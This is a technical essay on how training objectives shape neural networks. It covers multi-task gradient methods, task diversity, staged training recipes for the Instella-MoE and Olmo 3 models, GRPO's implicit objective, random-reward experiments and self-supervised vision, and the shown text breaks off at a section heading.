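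Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, say that two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, as it is here (−1). Lowering either loss by its own gradient would raise the other. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²)g₂ = (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

g₂ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖²)g₁ = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)

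The corrected gradients add up to (0.5, 1.5), a direction that lowers both losses. An older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), searches for the direction that maximizes the smallest improvement across tasks, with a penalty on long steps.

| Method | Direction | Weights on g₁ and g₂ | Fall in loss 1 | Fall in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | η |
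| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 and 1.5 | 0.5η | η |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2η | 0.2η |

As the weights column shows, a weighted sum of the losses with weights in the ratio 4 to 3 would have given an update in the same direction as PCGrad's. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, PCGrad amounts to giving the losses new weights at every step. With more than two tasks, the weights are partly random because PCGrad goes through the tasks in random order.

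Weights that keep changing need not belong to any fixed function. Take L₁ = x and L₂ = −x + y²/2, which have exactly the gradients above wherever y = 1. PCGrad's update field is then

(y²/(1 + y²), y + y/(1 + y²)).

At y = 1, changing y changes the update for x at a rate of 0.5, but changing x doesn't change the update for y. The field therefore fails the symmetry test, and because one of the two effects is zero, no change of units can make them equal. So PCGrad is not gradient descent on any function here, even though both tasks have ordinary explicit losses. The sum of those losses, y²/2, still falls until y reaches zero, so it is a Lyapunov function.

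*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad, unlike MGDA, has no clear objective even at a single step. Its guarantees are correspondingly weak. For two convex losses and small steps, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad ends either at the lowest total loss or at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. With more than two tasks, projection methods cannot guarantee an update that conflicts with none of them, according to *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025).

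### Does removing the conflict help?

If PCGrad produced much more capable networks than training on a plain sum of the task losses, it would be a case of useful learning that a single loss could not match. Yu and colleagues reported large gains, including more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning, but two groups that tested such claims in 2022 could not confirm them.

Kurin and colleagues compared the plain sum with several special optimisers on three sets of image tasks and on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. No optimiser consistently beat the sum once the sum had the usual safeguards against overfitting and unstable training. Kurin and colleagues attribute the earlier reinforcement-learning result largely to a baseline that did not put different tasks' rewards on a common scale. On 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while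 runs with PCGrad or MGDA took more than a week. They think the special methods help mostly by limiting overfitting, but they call this a partial explanation and do not rule out settings where the plain sum would do worse.

Xin and colleagues tested whether special optimisers could achieve better trade-offs between tasks than minimising a weighted sum of the task losses. They trained translation models from English into French and Chinese, with the share of French examples ranging from 10% to 90%. All the special methods landed on the same trade-off curve, and in most runs the weights they assigned to the tasks hardly changed. Which method looked best depended on how much each language counted towards the overall score. MGDA did better than PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score, but worse when the languages counted equally. Using the extra computation for a larger model instead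 improved the whole curve.

How often a task was sampled determined its weight in the expected loss, so a task that supplied 30% of the examples had a weight of 0.3. The share of arithmetic in pretraining text determines its weight in the same way.

Later work on language model pretraining mostly supports the critics. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the angles between task gradients in two models, one with 1 billion parameters learning six languages and one with 750 million parameters learning from six kinds of English text. Serious conflicts were rare, so PCGrad had little to correct and performed much like plain mixing. Changing the proportions of the data during training did help. In one test with English and Hindi, the model trained this way reached the baseline's accuracy 1.9 times as fast.

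*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests its title question by training small transformers, in 63 configurations, to draw coloured grids from descriptions and to answer questions about them. The amount of conflict early in training did not reliably predict how well a model would eventually do both tasks, and suppressing the conflict to varying degrees barely changed the final result. The average score was 0.814 for simply summing the task losses, 0.820 for their version of PCGrad and 0.694 for MGDA. They ran the experiments on a laptop and note that the results cannot refute any particular claim about large models.

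The best evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and open-ended chat together, with a different kind of reward for each. The two tasks' gradients often conflicted. PCGrad raised the average score from 25.9 to 30.1 for the Llama model and from 40.4 to 44.2 for the Qwen model. Applying it separately within each part of the network gave 30.2 and 44.9. These sizeable gains suggest that the 2022 finding does not hold for every kind of training. However, this was not quite the test that Xin and colleagues proposed, because Cai and colleagues tried only a few other proportions of mathematics and chat, in a separate experiment, and did not compare gradient surgery with the best trade-offs available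 from many different weightings. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that performance in this kind of training fell when tasks with large gradients got more weight, so the size of a gradient is a poor sign of how much there is to learn.

### How many tasks does it take to generalise?

The experiments on optimisers keep the tasks fixed and change how their gradients combine. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead kept the loss fixed and varied the number of different tasks in the data. They studied in-context learning, the ability of a trained network to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

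Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network saw up to 16 inputs x, each with a target equal to w·x plus some noise, and had to predict each target from its input and the earlier examples. Before training, the researchers drew M lists at random. Every training sequence used one of these lists with fresh inputs and noise, and the loss was always the average squared error. The researchers then tested the network on new lists.

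Because the problem is so artificial, we can write down the best possible predictor. If we know that only the M training tasks ever occur, it is an average of the M lists, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far. This predictor minimises the training loss. If we instead expect any list at all, the best predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to the examples and shrinks its slopes slightly towards zero.

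The two predictors can give very different estimates. Suppose each task is a single slope, the training tasks have slopes 1 and 3, and the noise has variance 0.25. A new task has slope 5, and the prompt gives the point x = 1, y = 5. The predictor limited to the training tasks puts almost all its weight on 3, however many such examples follow. Ridge regression estimates 4 after one example and about 4.7 after four.

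With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained behaved like the predictor limited to the training tasks, and they did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, the transformers came to resemble ridge regression. The turning point lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Over a range below that, training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the network further from ridge regression. Above the turning point, it improved the network's performance on tasks it had never seen. The turning point was the same whether the researchers added data through larger batches or longer training.

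Above the threshold, the network also had a higher training loss than the predictor based only on the training tasks. If it had matched that predictor, it would have lost its ability on new tasks. Its general ability therefore depended on not fully minimising the written objective, so some of the cause must lie in the training process or the architecture. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and making a small network larger raised it, as expected if the network generalises partly because it cannot easily store every task.

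Later papers have qualified the threshold. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) disputes the claim that above it the network moves only towards the general solution. In its experiments, networks also kept moving towards the memorising solution, sometimes faster than towards the general one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Memorising takes longer when there are more tasks, while the general mechanism forms at about the same pace, so with enough tasks the general mechanism forms first. A separate limit, set by the model's capacity, determines whether memorising can eventually take over. If this account is right, some of the generality in the original experiment may have depended on how long the network was trained.

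Still, the experiment shows unusually clearly that variety made the difference. The network can be described as having 33,000 objectives, one for each list, or as having one objective and 33,000 kinds of data, and the formula is the same either way. When the researchers changed the variety but held the total number of training sequences constant, networks trained on more variety could handle new tasks, while those trained on less could not. Outside reinforcement learning, changing how the gradients of different tasks combine has usually had small effects. The comparison suggests that variety matters more, although regression on random lists is very different from language, where nobody knows how to count the tasks.

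### Instructions, robots and games

In 2021 Google researchers applied the idea to language with instruction tuning. They took a pretrained model of 137 billion parameters and trained it further on more than 60 existing datasets, rewritten as plain instructions such as a request to translate a sentence. They tested the resulting model, FLAN, on whole families of tasks left out of this training. Without any worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Adding more families of training tasks generally improved results on the families left out, and training on the same tasks without the instructions worked much worse. The extra training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks.

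T0, an 11-billion-parameter model from a large academic collaboration in the same year, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task families it had not been trained on. Training on several wordings of each task also helped, even when the tasks stayed the same. Both models used the same ordinary text-prediction loss for every task. Both also started from pretrained models, so it is hard to say how much of their breadth was already there before they were trained on instructions.

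In 2022, DeepMind applied a single loss to a wider range of tasks with Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted recorded examples of these tasks into sequences of tokens and trained Gato to predict the text and actions in them. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. This showed that one network trained with one loss could perform very different tasks, but Gato had been trained on most of them and generally needed further training for new ones.

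Recent robot models have done better in new surroundings. π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence presented in 2025, tidies kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. The company had only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing such chores, and 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot and the web. Performance in new homes rose with the number of places in which the company had recorded the mobile robots, and with about 100 places it was close to that of a model trained in the test homes. Removing the data from other robots made the results clearly worse. The later stage of training used scalarisation again, adding a loss for producing smooth movements to the loss for predicting tokens, with a fixed weight between them.

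At the end of 2025, a team led by Nvidia researchers released NitroGen, a model trained to imitate 40,000 hours of recorded play from more than 1,000 games. After some further training on a game it had not seen, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained from scratch. The earlier training gave NitroGen a head start on new games, but this falls well short of playing them without further training.

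### XLand and the problem of a common score

All of these systems learned from recordings, so very different tasks could be scored on the same scale, the probability of the recorded text or action. An agent that learns from rewards has no such common scale across tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, by Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), describes the most thorough attempt to train a general agent without one.

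Their simulated world, XLand, generates three-dimensional landscapes with ramps, floors of different colours, and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Up to three players move around and carry objects, and each has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three. A goal combines simple conditions such as being near, on, seeing or holding something. For example, a goal might be to either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or see an opponent. A task consists of a landscape, a goal for every player and the behaviour of the other players. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and at every step a player receives a reward of 1 if its goal is met and 0 otherwise. The agent sees the scene and its own goal, but not the reward or the other players' goals.

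The sum of rewards across such tasks is nearly meaningless. An agent that starts next to the sphere it must stand near can collect 900 points by doing nothing, while a perfect player in a hard game might collect 50. The sum is even less informative in hide and seek, where the seeker scores whenever it sees the hider and the hider scores the rest of the time, so their undiscounted rewards always total 900. An agent that plays both sides against a copy of itself therefore averages 450 regardless of its skill.

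Stooke and colleagues therefore stopped maximising a single total and instead measured whether each generation of agents improved on the one before. They rescaled an agent's score on each task against the best play known so far, and looked at the percentiles of these scores over a large set of test tasks. The low percentiles show how well an agent does on the tasks it finds hardest, which an average would hide. They counted improvement across the percentiles as progress. This is closer to Pareto dominance than to a sum, because an agent that gained on hard tasks but lost on easy ones would not automatically count as better.

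In each generation, a population of agents learned by deep reinforcement learning. The system kept generating new tasks based on the agents' performance, and it kept adjusting the generator so that they continued to improve. Each new generation first learned to imitate the previous one, and it also played with and against earlier agents. The standard for measuring the agents rose as the best known play improved.

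Reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not produce a generally capable agent. When the researchers changed the distribution during training, the final agent, which had trained on about 700,000 games, earned at least some reward on every test task that a human could solve. It also coped with versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that were very different from its training games. Earning some reward is a low standard, since an agent could meet it by satisfying the goal for one step out of 900. The researchers describe generally useful but seldom optimal habits, such as moving objects around until a goal seemed to be satisfied. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task often improved the agent greatly, while an agent trained on that task from scratch often failed altogether.

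XLand is good evidence that designers can do without a fixed sum over tasks. It is weaker evidence about objectives in general, because every update still followed a reward that someone had specified, and people chose the language of goals, the rescaling and the rule for generating tasks. It also can't separate the effect of many objectives from the effect of varied data, since each new game brought both a new situation and a new reward. The number of objectives is itself debatable. Because the agent received its goal as part of its input, it could be described as training on 700,000 objectives, or as training across 700,000 games on the single objective of making the stated goal true for as long as possible.

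## How many objectives shape a current language model?

Objectives are easier to count in a language model whose developers publish the full training recipe. The makers of the leading commercial models don't, but a team at the chip maker AMD did in September 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the losses, data and length of every training stage for a model with 16 billion parameters. The model competes with other small open models, not with the strongest commercial ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar sequence of stages for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and explains in more detail how their developers chose the data.

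| Stage of Instella-MoE | What training lowers or raises | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lowers next-token loss plus two smaller terms | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Lowers the same sum with one weight reduced | About 100 billion tokens, in three variants |
| Long-context training | Lowers next-token loss on texts of up to 64,000 tokens | About 194 billion tokens, then 20 billion |
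| Supervised fine-tuning | Lowers next-token loss on worked answers | 2.9 million examples, then 512,000 |
| Preference tuning | Raises better answers relative to worse ones | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Raises the share of instructions obeyed | 29,800 prompts |
| Distillation | Lowers the distance from two teacher models | The model's own answers |

These stages use six different formulas, counting the two smaller terms in pretraining. The amount of computation varies greatly between stages. For Olmo 3, building the base model (the model before any post-training) took over 90% of the computation and used next-token prediction throughout.

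### Three losses in one sum

Instella-MoE is a mixture of experts. Nearly every layer contains 64 small networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to six of them. Only 2.8 billion of the parameters work on any one token, which saves computation. In pretraining, the loss is

L = L_next + 0.3·L_second + 0.0001·L_balance.

L_next is the usual cross-entropy. L_second applies the same formula to an extra layer that predicts one token further ahead. The finished model does not use this layer to generate text, so the layer's purpose is to improve the layers beneath it.

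L_balance discourages the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. As *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains, neglected experts receive too little gradient to learn from, while popular ones become bottlenecks. The usual form of this loss, for n experts, is

L_balance = n Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. Suppose there are two experts with shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is 2(0.45 + 0.10) = 1.10, compared with 1 for an even split. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the shares as they are, because they count whole tokens, so the slope comes from the probabilities alone. It is 1.5 for the busy expert and 0.5 for the other, and descent therefore shifts probability towards the neglected one.

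All this is ordinary scalarisation, which combines several objectives into a single function for each setting of their weights. Pretraining took about 423,000 steps of nearly 17 million tokens each, and the cross-entropy fell to roughly 1.7 nats.

### Balancing experts without a loss

A heavily weighted balance loss can hurt prediction, because it pulls against experts' specialisation. Instella-MoE therefore relies mainly on a rule that *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) traces to DeepSeek-V3, a large model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024. Each expert has a number bᵢ, its bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when it selects the top six. After each step the training program counts the tokens nᵢ that went to each expert, compares them with the average n̄, and sets

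bᵢ ← bᵢ + u·sign(n̄ − nᵢ).

At each step, the bias of an overloaded expert falls by u and the bias of an underused expert rises by u, where u is 0.001 in Instella-MoE. Suppose a token can go to only one of two experts, an overloaded one with a score of 0.500 and an underused one with a score of 0.491. After five steps, the adjusted scores are 0.495 and 0.496, so the token goes to the second expert. The bias affects only this choice, and the layer uses the original scores when it combines the experts' outputs.

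Like a thermostat, the rule corrects deviations from a target, in this case equal loads, without using a loss or a gradient. Its update rate, u, needs tuning. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that u = 0.0001 made the biases adapt too slowly, while u = 0.01 made them fluctuate late in training. Making the correction proportional to the imbalance improved the balance slightly but not the model's performance.

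Although the biases are a tiny part of the model, they determine which experts process which tokens, and so which weights the gradient changes. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of balancing during preference tuning. With balancing on, this stage made the model less accurate, and 54% of tokens had a different top expert afterwards. With balancing off, only 5% did, and accuracy no longer suffered. They switched off the balance loss and the bias rule together, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible, but the step sizes suggest it was the bias rule. The learning rate in this stage was 0.00000008, and there were about 440 steps. With an Adam-type optimiser, as in pretraining, gradients could hardly have moved any weight by more than 0.0001 in total, while a bias could have moved by 0.44.

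### Choosing the text

The formula for next-token loss doesn't specify how much weight each kind of text should get. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues chose these weights with a second optimisation. They trained many tiny models (30 million parameters each) on different mixtures of text. For each test task, they then fitted a formula to predict a model's loss on the correct answers from its training mixture. Finally, they searched for the mixture with the lowest average predicted loss across tasks, while limiting how often any source could repeat.

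Code made up about 1.5% of the tokens in the pool of available text but 6.9% of the final training mixture, so its weight in the loss more than quadrupled. Models of 1 billion parameters trained on the optimised web mixture did better on average than those trained on the natural one, but slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks. The optimised mixture was different for question answering, mathematics and code.

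Benchmarks therefore influenced which text the gradients were computed from, which makes high scores on those benchmarks weaker evidence of general capability. As a safeguard, Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks that they did not run until the release. The 32-billion-parameter model beat its predecessor on all four, including by 77.6 to 64.6 on a set of varied reasoning tasks. The improvement extended beyond the tests used to choose the data, though much besides the data had changed between the two models.

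Mid-training keeps the next-token loss but switches to a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text. Olmo 3's collection had 100 billion tokens and was rich in mathematics, code, questions with answers, and written-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues also ran this stage with two deliberately unbalanced data mixtures.

| Mid-training mixture | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice outside science | Other question answering |
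|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| No question answering or instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Balanced mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

The loss formula was the same in all three runs. Between the first mixture and the second, the mathematics score more than doubled, while scores on the question-answering tests fell by seven to nine points. The team reached the balanced mixture as a compromise over five rounds of trials. In some of these trials they also briefly fine-tuned the model, so they selected partly for how well the next stage would work.

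Much of this text came from other language models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote many of the reasoning examples, and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote web pages about mathematics. A model that learns to predict such text learns to imitate systems trained with reinforcement learning. In one comparison, adding instructions and reasoning examples raised the average score of Olmo 3's base model from 48.8 to 50.7. The base model's own training used no rewards, but some of its ability may come from the rewards used to train those other models.

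### A chain is not a sum

The mid-training text makes up less than 2% of Olmo 3's training data, so it would have had a weight of less than 2% in the loss if it had been mixed into pretraining from the start. Ettinger and colleagues save small, valuable sources for the end of training because they have much more influence there. The order of training stages therefore affects the result, unlike the order of terms in a sum.

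Two parameters are enough to show this. Suppose the first stage minimises x² + y² and ends exactly at its minimum, (0, 0). The second stage takes five steps of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.05, on

(x − 10)² + 4(y − 10)².

Each step multiplies the remaining distance to 10 by 0.9 for x and by 0.6 for y, because the loss is steeper in y. Training therefore stops at (4.10, 9.22).

Now minimise a weighted sum instead, with weight 1 − w on the first loss and w on the second. Its minimum is at

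x = 10w, y = 40w/(1 + 3w).

Getting x = 4.10 requires w = 0.41, which gives y = 7.35, while getting y = 9.22 requires w to be about 0.75, which gives x of about 7.5. So no choice of weights puts the minimum at x = 4.10, y = 9.22, where the chain stops.

The chain's result is also worse than it needs to be. At (4.10, 9.22), the two losses are 101.8 and 37.3. Both are lower, at 99.2 and 31.8, at the minimum of the weighted sum with w = 0.55, which is (5.5, 8.30). The order of the stages also matters. Starting at the second loss's minimum, (10, 10), and taking five steps on the first leads to (5.90, 5.90). In the original order, a long enough second stage would end at (10, 10), and the first objective would have no effect on the result. The number of steps and the learning rate determine how much each objective counts, as the weights do in a sum, but their effect is uneven because the parameters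 move furthest where the new loss is steepest.

After mid-training, Instella-MoE solved 77.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Training on long documents then reduced this to 62.8%. Liu and colleagues added a stage to recover the lost skill and tried four training mixtures for it. The one they chose raised the score to 81.5%, but the averages on two sets of long-document tests fell from 43.7 to 41.5 and from 83.9 to 79.4. Training in stages let them see what had got worse before deciding what to repair, whereas with a single weighted sum of objectives they would have had to settle these trade-offs in advance.

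### Averaging the weights

One step in the recipe, averaging the parameters of separately trained models, uses neither a loss nor training examples. Liu and colleagues ran mid-training three times from the same starting point, on slightly different text, and then averaged the three models. Their mean scores on twelve benchmarks were 79.2, 79.1 and 79.7, and the averaged model scored 80.9. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues averaged two runs that differed only in their random seeds. The averaged model scored 2.9 points higher in mathematics than one run and 1.6 points higher than the other.

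Averaging does not guarantee such a gain. For a bowl-shaped loss, the loss at the average of two points is never higher than the average of their losses, but this does not hold for every loss. For example, (θ² − 1)² has minima at θ = 1 and θ = −1. Two runs that reach these minima each have a loss of 0, but their average, θ = 0, has a loss of 1. Averaging probably works here because runs from a common starting point stay within one broad valley. No update in any of the three runs produced the averaged network, and the designers kept it because it did well on benchmarks.

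### Examples, preferences and rewards

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which applies next-token loss to worked answers, including their reasoning. When progress slowed, Liu and colleagues tested the model on held-out questions and had another language model analyse its mistakes. A larger model turned these analyses into search queries, which were used to select 512,000 further examples. Training on them gave an average score of 74.4, compared with 72.9 for the same number of examples drawn at random. The loss function stayed the same, but the model's errors now influenced which examples it was trained on.

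Preference tuning used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example contains one prompt and two answers. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. The better answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse ones from a model with 0.6 billion. The average benchmark score rose from 71.6 to 72.7, but the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 81.5 to 77.1.

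The reinforcement learning that followed targeted this weakness. Each prompt came with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, and the reward was the share of them that the answer met. An answer without a properly formatted block of reasoning received no reward. The reward differed from the test's scoring, because an answer that met two requirements out of three received two thirds of the reward in training but would have scored zero on the test. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit because it provides more to learn from. After 1,400 steps, the IFEval score had risen from 77.1 to 84.1, but the score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, had dropped from 73.2 to 65.2.

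Olmo 3's training used a broader set of rewards in this stage, covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Only some of the model's answers could be checked automatically.

### What GRPO optimises

The usual algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a checker gives each one a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and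 the question has no effect on the update.

GRPO's designers specified these steps, and it isn't obvious that the steps climb any particular function. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that they do when answers are simply right or wrong. Let p be the model's probability of answering a given question correctly. With a large group, the average update is

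∇p / √(p(1 − p)),

because subtracting the mean leaves the average direction, ∇p, unchanged, and √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. This is exactly the gradient of

2 arcsin √p.

GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of this quantity over all questions. For small groups, the exact function is more complicated, but it also depends only on p and increases with p.

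Davis and Recht apply the same analysis to two older methods. REINFORCE, in its plainest form, multiplies each answer's update by that answer's reward, so it uses gradient ascent to maximize p itself. Rejection sampling trains only on the correct answers, which approximately maximizes log p. The slope of each function shows how much weight the method gives to raising p on an easy or a hard question.

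| Method | Function of p | Slope at p = 0.01 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |

GRPO gives as much weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right as to those it nearly always gets wrong. Davis and Recht know of no good reason for this and see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. A sufficiently flexible model that reached the exact maximum of any of the three would always answer correctly. The choice of function matters when training stops short of the maximum or the questions compete, because the function's slope then acts as a weight on each question. These weights change during training, as PCGrad's do. PCGrad's updates need not be the gradient of any function, but GRPO's are, because the weight on each question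 depends only on the model's success at that question.

Liu and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation, which, on Davis and Recht's analysis, makes the objective the average reward again, multiplied by a constant 7/8 for their groups of eight. But they also discarded groups with identical rewards and drew new ones to fill the batch, and they updated the model using answers from a slightly older version of it, neither of which the derivation covers. The derivation also doesn't cover clipping, which stops an update from moving a token's probability too far from its value when the model wrote the answer.

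Davis and Recht also stress that the model must already succeed sometimes. If it answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer less than 1% of the time, and the other groups contain nothing to reinforce. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore depends on abilities that earlier objectives produced.

### Training on random rewards

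If the earlier stages supply most of the ability, the content of the reward may matter less than expected. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) tested this by rewarding a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families improved little under random rewards or got worse.

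This is puzzling because if a coin flip decides each reward, the expected reward is the same whatever the model writes, so the average update before clipping is zero. Any consistent improvement must come from some other part of the process.

Shao and colleagues suggested that random rewards helped because of clipping. If clipping limits an increase to 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the limit, which is impossible, so clipping never blocks its increases. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, and on this account random rewards strengthened a habit that happened to help.

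Others suspected contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains, and the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset. Ettinger and colleagues responded by releasing a set of reinforcement-learning problems without those that matched Olmo 3's earlier training text. However, contamination doesn't always raise scores. They found all of GSM8K in their mid-training data, and the model scored higher on GSM8K after they removed it.

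Proponents of a third explanation emphasize the strength of the starting model. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and they report gains outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. *Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

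*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the effect depends on the model and the prompt. Training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts of random tokens had a sharply different result when an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Two starting models also changed by different amounts after training on identical answers with identical random rewards. The proposed explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

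Random rewards may thus bring out an ability the model already has, but these experiments give no reason to think they can create one. The content of the reward clearly mattered for Instella-MoE, where rewarding the model for following instructions improved just that skill and made it worse at competition mathematics.

### Many teachers, one loss

Liu and colleagues did not release the model that came out of reinforcement learning. They went back to the model from before that stage and trained it by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the probabilities of a teacher. The student wrote its own answers to a mixture of prompts, and each token received the advantage

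Aₜ = log p_teacher − log p_student.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the advantage is 0.59 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.25, the advantage is −0.69 and the token becomes less likely. On average, these updates lower the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Because each advantage is calculated for a single token, the update doesn't account for how an early word changes the text that follows, so it is not the full gradient of the divergence over whole answers.

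For prompts about following instructions, the teacher was the model produced by reinforcement learning. For all other prompts, it was a frozen copy of the initial student, so the advantages started at zero and kept the student close to that copy.

| Model | IFEval | AIME 2025 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.1 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 84.1 | 65.2 | 74.0 |
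| After distillation | 83.7 | 73.4 | 75.7 |

Distillation kept nearly all the gain in following instructions and avoided the loss in mathematics. The reward affected the released model only through a teacher, since no update to that model in this stage used the reward directly.

DeepSeek's most recent series relies on this arrangement more heavily. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each field, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each expert trained on its own supervised examples and then with GRPO, using rewards suited to its field. A single student model then learned from all the experts by minimising reverse KL divergence. This last stage uses one kind of loss, but its targets come from models trained with many different rewards.

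## Do self-supervised image and video models minimise any function?

Many self-supervised image and video models have a written loss but use a stop-gradient in training. Ponce and colleagues proved that models trained this way do not in general follow the gradient of any smooth function. Some of the most widely useful vision models are among them, so they are a good test of whether a network must descend a function to become capable.

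### Two views of one image

An encoder is a network that computes a list of numbers, called a representation, from an image. It could learn by filling in hidden pixels, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word, but Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* that learning a good representation may not require that much detail.

A common alternative is to make two altered copies of a photograph, called views, by cropping it at random, flipping it, blurring it or changing its colours. Training then brings the representations of the two views together. With an encoder f and views x and y, the simplest loss is the average of

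‖f(x) − f(y)‖².

To lower this loss, the encoder has to ignore the crop and the colours. Researchers hope it will keep what the views have in common, such as the kind of animal in the picture.

However, an encoder can reach a loss of exactly zero by ignoring the image and giving the same output every time. This failure is called collapse. In partial collapse, the outputs vary along only a few of the available dimensions. Supervised learning does not have this problem because people supply different labels for different images. Here the network produces both the prediction and the target, so it can make the task trivial.

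Contrastive methods prevent collapse by also pushing apart the representations of different photographs. They tend to need many comparisons. SimCLR, a 2020 example, worked best with batches of about 4,096 images.

### BYOL and SimSiam

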